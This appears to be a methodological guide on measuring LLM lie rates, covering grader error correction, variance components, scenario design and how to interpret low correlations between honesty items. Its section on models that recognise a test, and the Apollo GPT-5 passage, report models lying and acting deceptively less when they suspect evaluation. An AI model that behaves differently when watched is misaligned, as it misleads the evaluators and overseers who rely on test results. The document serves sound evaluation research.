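Suppose a model lies 5 per cent of the time, and the grader catches 90 per cent of lies but also flags 5 per cent of honest answers. The observed lying rate is .90 × .05 + .05 × .95, or 9.25 per cent. More than half of the answers the grader flags are honest. With 10,000 scenarios, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be more than 4 points too high.

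*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses this equation to recover the true rate:

true lie rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of lies caught − false-alarm rate)

Here the correction gives .0425 ÷ .85, or 5 per cent. But people have to label some answers by hand to estimate the grader's errors. If they check only 100 honest answers and the grader has flagged five of them, the false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The corrected lie rate then has a standard error of about 2.4 points, even with unlimited scenarios.

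The hand-labelled answers also have to resemble those in the evaluation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one correction to several models, because a grader's errors can differ between them. In the example, if a second model also lied 5 per cent of the time but the grader flagged only 2 per cent of its honest answers, its observed rate would be 6.4 per cent. The first model would appear considerably less honest even though both lie equally often.

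A reliability coefficient will not reveal these errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew every correct verdict. KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was .5223 for the model's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones. The coefficient mostly reflected how the answers varied. Comparing the two sets of verdicts directly showed that the model credited 10.4 per cent of the missing points but rejected only 0.1 per cent of those present.

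### Adding graders

Graders may also favour different models. If one grader is more lenient with a particular model, that advantage is the same over 100 scenarios as over 10,000. For a single grader, the highest possible reliability is therefore

variance between models ÷ (variance between models + model-by-grader variance)

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured these components with 350,000 judgements of answers to general requests, scored from 0 to 5. When the pool consisted of six current graders, the limit for one grader ranged from .80 to .93 across four sets of items. Adding three graders to the pool, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, lowered the range to .60 to .79. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, a single current grader could not reach .80 with any number of items, but five graders could with 30.

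The wording of the question mattered even more. When Anand asked graders which of two answers was better, the limit for one grader rose to .99. But a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first, so evaluators who use this method should show each pair in both orders.

Graders may agree more readily about lies than about general quality. In support of this, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in emotional support conversations, a scoring guide based on things a grader can count reduced disagreement between strong graders by 85 per cent. "Does the reply state that the test passed?" should therefore be a better question for a grader than "How honest is the reply?" The paper also found that scores differed about 15 times as much between graders as when the same grader scored again, so asking the same grader again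 helps little.

Adding graders removes only the errors they don't share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate primary-school mathematics lessons. The models agreed more with one another than with trained human raters, and combining their ratings worsened the match with pupils' actual progress. If every grader mistakes a polite evasion for an honest answer, their agreement may make the mistake look like a reliable finding. An evaluator needs human labels or known facts to detect such a bias.

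### Scenarios that differ from real use

Random sampling supports conclusions only about the pool the scenarios come from. MASK's pool, for instance, consists of prompts that tend to provoke lies. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that hand-written prompts can also be narrow or recognisable as tests.

The answer format can matter as much as the topic. In Gringras's study, replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on the same items. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. Either way, adding more scenarios in a single format would not reveal the difference.

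Drawing prompts from real conversations reduces the problem. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes how researchers take recent conversations with an older model and replace its reply with one from a new model. They can check their forecasts against the new model's behaviour after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method worked better than assuming the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases compared.

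These are small numbers from a company assessing its own method, but the check against later behaviour is valuable. The method is less useful for situations that people have not yet brought to a model, such as a new kind of job. Some lies are also rare in real conversations, so an evaluator still needs difficult scenarios to find them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may be more honest when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 60 per cent of the scenarios as tests, and lies in 2 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. The evaluation will show a lie rate of about 5 per cent, and more scenarios will only make that figure more precise. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, its lie rate there will be 10 per cent.

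Models' awareness of being tested has already affected evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of such awareness Apollo had observed.

Mentioning a test does not prove that the model behaves differently because of it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes more direct evidence from an Anthropic experiment, in which researchers suppressed a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. Misaligned behaviour then increased moderately, while suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect. The experiment covered misaligned behaviour in general, so it does not show how much the rate of lying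 would change.

The bias could instead raise the measured lie rate. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models may misbehave in tests to please the researchers. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the true lie rate is higher than the measured one.

More realistic scenarios help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable because models do not yet perform many high-stakes tasks in practice. A model that suddenly has control of a power station, for example, has good evidence that it is being tested. Simulations based on ordinary conversations avoid much of this problem. In OpenAI's study, models classified them as tests about as often as they did real conversations.

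### Planning the evaluation

An evaluator can turn these calculations into a plan in five steps.

1. **Define the range of situations.** The evaluator decides which system to test, including its instructions and whether it reasons before answering, and which situations the score should cover. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) recommends including failed tasks and pressure to exaggerate success, with priority for claims that people use to decide whether to approve or stop an action. Without a defined range, nobody can say whether the scenarios are a fair sample.

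2. **Run a pilot.** The team behind *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) runs 100 random items ten times each. An honesty pilot should also include many families, several models if the aim is to rank them, and at least two graders, with some answers labelled by hand. The evaluator should check that repeated answers are really new. Anand found that 99.8 per cent of the graders' repeats were at first stored copies of earlier replies, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

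3. **Estimate the variance components.** Run variance is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. The variance of the scenario averages is slightly too large to serve as scenario variance, because it still contains some run variance. If it is .1024 with ten runs each and the run variance is .064, the evaluator subtracts .064 ÷ 10 and gets .096. The same kind of subtraction separates families from scenarios.

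4. **Choose the numbers.** With the components from the earlier example, a standard error of 2 points requires 560 scenarios in 112 families of five, or 1,160 in 58 families of 20. With fewer than 40 families, no number of scenarios would be enough. If the evaluator also wants to rank models or rule out rare lies, the largest of the resulting numbers applies.

5. **Report results by family.** Each family needs its own lie rate, number of scenarios and standard error, along with the number of inconclusive cases. The report should also give the grader's error rates.

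Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* shows why the last step matters. Across all the test environments, GPT-5 acted deceptively less often when it said it was being tested, which suggested that awareness made it behave better. But there was no consistent link within individual environments. The overall pattern arose because some environments produced more awareness and less deception than others, which an average over all of them could not have revealed.

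## How to read low correlations between honesty test items

An evaluator who reports lie rates by scenario family can also check whether the same models lie in each family. Suppose that, across models, lying in a scenario about denying a known fact correlates at .10 with lying in a scenario about inventing a statistic. Even if a single honesty trait lay behind both, random error, similar models, unequal lie rates or a small sample could each produce a correlation this low. The .10 alone therefore doesn't show that honesty under one kind of pressure is almost unrelated to honesty under the other.

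### Random error

If a model lies in a scenario 40 per cent of the time, chance determines whether it lies on the one run that the evaluator records. This pulls the correlation between test items towards zero, as oversleeping did at Carleton College.

The evaluator can check for this by running each scenario ten times and correlating the averages. The table shows what to expect if single runs correlate at .10 and both scenarios are equally reliable.

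| Reliability of one run | Correlation corrected for attenuation | Expected correlation between ten-run averages |
|---|---|---|
| .20 | .50 | .36 |
| .50 | .20 | .18 |
| .80 | .13 | .12 |

Random error caused much of the apparent inconsistency if averaging ten runs raises the correlation from about .10 to .36, but it is not the main cause if the correlation stays at about .10.

The repeats should include different wordings of each scenario, so that a model's reaction to one wording does not count as a lasting difference.

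The correction can fail badly when reliability is low. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two measures of how hard images are for a computer to classify. They had about 500 images in each of 100 classes and averaged each measure over two training runs. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives an enormous result. For example, if two scenarios each have an estimated reliability of .01, an observed correlation of .10 becomes 10.

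Li and Ni prove that using separate runs for the correlation and the reliabilities does not solve this. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In a simulation with 500 cases, this method more than halved the mean squared error. Few honesty evaluations include even 50 models, so adding runs is usually safer than relying on a large correction.

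### Little spread between models

Now suppose that one trait does drive everything, so that each model has a single lie rate that applies in every scenario. If the average lie rate is 10 per cent, the score on one run of one scenario again has a variance of .09. Two scenarios have nothing in common except the differences between models' lie rates, so

correlation between two scenarios = variance of the models' lie rates ÷ variance of one score

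| Standard deviation of the models' lie rates | Correlation between two scenarios, one run each |
|---|---|
| 20 points | .44 |
| 10 points | .11 |
| 5 points | .03 |
| 2 points | .004 |

Honesty is equally unified in all four rows. In the last row the correlation is almost zero because the models are almost equally honest.

The evaluator should therefore estimate how much the models' lie rates differ, and subtract the spread that chance would produce, before interpreting any correlation. If the remaining standard deviation is 2 points, both a single trait and several separate traits would produce correlations near zero.

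Zhu showed the effect of spread in a simulation of the science-marking study. He kept the grader's error rate at 4.72 per cent and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 rose from .01 to .68. In the real data, the ten checklist items correlated at only .098 on average even when Zhu used the correct verdicts, so the grader's errors cannot explain the low correlation.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests of ability and safety. They left out four tests on which the best model scored only slightly better than the median one, because the rankings on those tests meant little.

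Adding some very dishonest models would increase the spread in honesty and raise the correlations between items. This is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know whether honesty is a single trait across all models. A company choosing between five leading models would learn less from the higher correlations, since they might come entirely from the gap between those five and the rest.

### Unequal lie rates

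If each model gets one yes-or-no score per scenario, the lie rates limit how high the correlation can be. Suppose 10 per cent of models lie in scenario A and 50 per cent in scenario B. The two scenarios agree as closely as possible when every model that lies in A also lies in B. Even then, 40 per cent of models lie only in B. The covariance is the share of models that lie in both, minus the share expected by chance:

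highest covariance = .10 − (.10 × .50) = .05

The standard deviations are .30 and .50, so the highest possible correlation is .05 ÷ .15, or .33. An observed correlation of .10 is nearly a third of that maximum. If the lie rates were 1 per cent and 50 per cent, the maximum would be .10.

One remedy is the *tetrachoric correlation*, which Karl Pearson introduced. It assumes that each model has an underlying tendency to lie in each scenario, that these tendencies follow a bell curve across models, and that a model lies when its tendency exceeds the scenario's threshold. Each scenario's lie rate determines its threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the tendencies in two scenarios that would produce the observed number of models lying in both.

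For example, suppose that 20 of 200 models lie in A, 100 lie in B, and 13 lie in both. About ten would lie in both by chance alone. The ordinary correlation is .10, but the tetrachoric correlation is about .22. The next table starts with underlying tendencies that correlate at .50 and shows the ordinary correlations that result.

| Lie rates in the two scenarios | Highest possible ordinary correlation | Ordinary correlation if the tendencies correlate at .50 |
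|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | .33 |
| 10% and 10% | 1.00 | .25 |
| 10% and 50% | .33 | .23 |
| 1% and 50% | .10 | .09 |

Scoring a tendency to lie as a yes or a no lowers the correlation between two items, even when their lie rates are equal. Unequal rates lower it further. Opposite tendencies are also hard to detect when lies are rare. If two scenarios each have a lie rate of 10 per cent, their correlation cannot fall below −.11, even if no model lies in both.

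Factor analysis of ordinary correlations between yes-or-no items can therefore make a trait look more divided than it is. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* describes a simulation by Green in which this method generally found more factors than were used to generate the data. Applied to honesty scenarios, it might produce one factor for scenarios where lies are common and another for scenarios where they are rare, which a researcher could mistake for two kinds of honesty.

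The tetrachoric correlation depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (2024), which covers a more general version of the method, explains that the correlation cannot be estimated without this assumption. With two yes-or-no scores, the method estimates two thresholds and one correlation from a table with only three independent proportions, so it always fits perfectly and the fit cannot reveal a wrong assumption. *CFA with binary variables in small samples* gives the example of an HIV test, where the underlying condition is itself a yes or a no. Lying could be similar in some scenarios, for instance if training has taught a few models to report failed tests as passed and the others never do.

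In small samples, the tetrachoric correlation can also come out as 1 by chance. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) defines it only for cases in which all four combinations occur: lying in both scenarios, in neither, only in the first, or only in the second. Suppose 25 models face two unrelated scenarios, with a lie rate of 10 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second. Only two or three models lie in the first scenario. If two do, there is a one-in-four chance that both also lie in the second. No model then lies only in the first scenario, so one of the four combinations is missing and the best-fitting correlation is 1.

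Estimates for different pairs of items can also contradict one another. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates tetrachoric correlations from language models' answers, then replaces the resulting matrix with the nearest mathematically possible one. A simpler option, if the evaluator can repeat the test many times, is to average each item's scores across runs. The averages are rates instead of yes-or-no scores, so these limits become less severe.

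### Too few models

Chance can make a correlation low, high or negative when there are few models. The usual calculation converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which its errors roughly follow a bell curve:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

standard error of z = 1 ÷ √(number of models − 3)

The evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts the two results back to correlations.

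| Independent models | 95% interval when the observed correlation is .10 | 95% interval when it is .20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −.57 to .69 | −.49 to .74 |
| 25 | −.31 to .48 | −.21 to .55 |
| 100 | −.10 to .29 | .00 to .38 |
| 400 | .00 to .20 | .10 to .29 |

With 25 models, an observed correlation of .10 is compatible with a moderate negative relationship, none at all, or a fairly strong positive one. Distinguishing .10 from zero takes nearly 400 independent models. Running each model more times cannot make up for having few models. Averaging the correlations over many pairs of scenarios is more stable, but every pair still depends on the same models.

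The result is less certain than the table indicates when some of the models are related. If 25 models come from ten developers and each developer's models behave identically, the first row of the table applies instead of the second. To allow for this, Desai and colleagues drew whole families of related models at random, with replacement, to form a new sample, then recalculated the correlations, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the correlations depend on which families happened to be in the study.

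High stability between runs does not reduce this uncertainty. Contreras points out that the near-perfect correlations between runs in his study concern the same 25 models, so they don't establish that his five scales would hold for a new set of models.

The choice of models can also affect the correlation through a third variable, such as size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between reasoning tasks fell from .64 to .48 after the analysis removed the effect of model size. Size could instead hide a relationship. Suppose it correlates at .50 with lying about statistics, because larger models invent more convincing ones, but at −.50 with denying known facts. If the two kinds of lying correlate at .10, the correlation with size held constant is

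(.10 + .50 × .50) ÷ (1 − .50²) = .35 ÷ .75 = .47

Among models of similar size, those that lie more in one scenario would then also tend to lie more in the other.

### Different dispositions

Correlations may also be low because models differ in what makes them lie. One model might lie to agree with the user and another to hide its own mistakes, just as Martin lies to avoid blame and Nora to spare people's feelings. If so, scenarios from the same family should correlate more strongly than scenarios from different families, and the gap should remain after correction for random error. The evaluator needs several scenarios from each family to detect this pattern.

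*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides some evidence that models tend to misbehave under the same conditions on MASK, though each one probably departs from the common pattern in its own way. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often 12 models and variants misbehaved under different conditions. On MASK, the average rates of the other models predicted a given model's rates with a correlation of .73 across conditions. They also estimated how much of the remaining variation was stable instead of random, and MASK ranked in the middle of their nine evaluations. They caution that their estimates depend on which models they included.

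Desai and colleagues studied tests of safety concepts other than honesty, and found that tests of the same concept often ranked models differently. For refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and bias, many of the correlations were near or below zero. Low correlations like these can easily mislead. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are badly made, since such concepts may have several parts.

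They also found that tests correlated more strongly when they shared a format or a concept, and that format was the better predictor. When they considered the two together, the coefficient was .28 for format and .14 for concept. If an evaluator writes the factual scenarios as multiple-choice questions and the statistical ones as open requests, low correlations between the families may therefore result from the difference in format.

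Li and Ni found that prompt format can change which model scores higher on a test of school science. Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 percentage points below Llama-3.2-3B when the prompt contained no solved examples, but 16.6 points above it when the prompt contained two. Llama's score dropped because of how the examples were presented, not because it could not learn from them. The drop disappeared when Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns in the conversation.

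The evaluator can separate the effects of format and disposition by writing scenarios from both families in both formats. If models have different dispositions, scenarios from different families will correlate weakly even when they share a format. If format is responsible for the low correlations, scenarios from the same family will correlate weakly when their formats differ.

### When nothing varies

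Perfect consistency can make a reliability coefficient impossible to calculate. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told models that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and that someone had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the lowest rating on all four scales in 99.5 per cent of 210 responses.

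The researchers tried to calculate Cronbach's alpha for the four ratings, treating each response like a person taking a four-item test. Alpha was .92 for 199 people and .88 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they could report only "no variance", because the model was more consistent than the people or GPT-4o and its ratings had almost no variance from which to calculate alpha.

The same model's alpha varied widely when the statement was about other jobs. It was .47 for butchers, whose ratings were again nearly all close to the minimum, and .95 for firefighters, whose ratings varied more. The four scales were the same each time, so the .47 does not mean that they measured different things for butchers.

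An honesty evaluation would have this problem if 20 models told the truth in all 500 scenarios. Every item would have zero variance, so alpha would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If one model then told a single lie, the variance of the total would equal the variance of that one item, and alpha would be exactly 0. A reader who treated alpha as a measure of honesty would think the models had failed, although they had told only one lie in 10,000 answers. The evaluator should report the number of lies and an upper limit on the lie rate instead of alpha.

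Blandfort and Pawar record an undefined correlation as zero when a model predicts the same rate of misbehaviour for every condition. This is fair because such a prediction cannot show where misbehaviour is more likely. But if two scenarios produce no lies, recording their correlation as zero would wrongly suggest that honesty in one is unrelated to honesty in the other.

### Two opposite mistakes

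As the 10-point row above shows, a single shared honesty trait can produce a correlation of almost exactly .10 between single scenarios, because one scenario reveals so little. Averaging 100 such scenarios would still rank the models reliably. A correlation of .10 between single scenarios is therefore not enough to show that honesty is fragmented.

It is equally wrong to dismiss every weak correlation as noise. If noise is the cause, the correlation will rise as the evaluator adds runs. The Carleton correlations reached only about .20 even after correction. Someone who defends a general honesty trait by blaming random error, then spread, then the sample, without checking any of them, makes the claim impossible to refute.

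### Reading a correlation matrix

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 unrelated models on six scenarios with open questions, three about denying facts (D1 to D3) and three about inventing statistics (S1 to S3). The evaluator runs each scenario ten times per model and averages the results, and these averages have a reliability of .80. The overall lie rate in every scenario is between 40 and 60 per cent, but individual models differ widely. The correlations, which are invented, are as follows.

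| | D1 | D2 | D3 | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1 | .56 | .52 | .12 | .08 | .10 |
| D2 | | 1 | .48 | .06 | .14 | .10 |
| D3 | | | 1 | .10 | .08 | .12 |
| S1 | | | | 1 | .50 | .54 |
| S2 | | | | | 1 | .46 |
| S3 | | | | | | 1 |

The 15 correlations average .26, but almost none of them are close to that value. Scenarios about facts correlate with one another at .52 on average, and scenarios about statistics at .50. The nine correlations between a scenario about facts and one about statistics average .10.

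Dividing by .80 to correct for random error raises the average correlations within families to .65 and .63, but the average between families only to .13. Neither random error nor a lack of spread can explain this gap, because both would have lowered the correlations within families too. The differences in lie rates are too small to limit the correlations much.

Next, the evaluator adds up each family's three scenarios and correlates the two totals:

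correlation between totals = .90 ÷ √(6.12 × 6.00) = .15

The .90 is the sum of the nine correlations between families, and 6.12 and 6.00 are the variances of the totals. The totals have alphas of .76 and .75, so correcting for attenuation gives about .20. This is higher than .13 because correcting this way also counts variance specific to a single scenario as error.

With 100 models, the 95 per cent interval for the uncorrected .15 runs from −.05 to .34, and the same correction raises its upper end to about .45. The two families may therefore reflect a weak or moderate common tendency to lie, or none, but they almost certainly do not measure the same trait. With only 25 models, the corrected upper end would be close to .70, and the evaluator could not rule out a strong common trait.

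In the same matrix, a model's total on the three factual scenarios correlates at only .11 with how often it lies in S1, whereas its total on S2 and S3 correlates at .61. A company that wants a model to write statistical reports should therefore use the statistics score rather than the factual one. A single honesty score over all six scenarios would hide this difference, even though its alpha would be .68, close to the .70 that many researchers accept.
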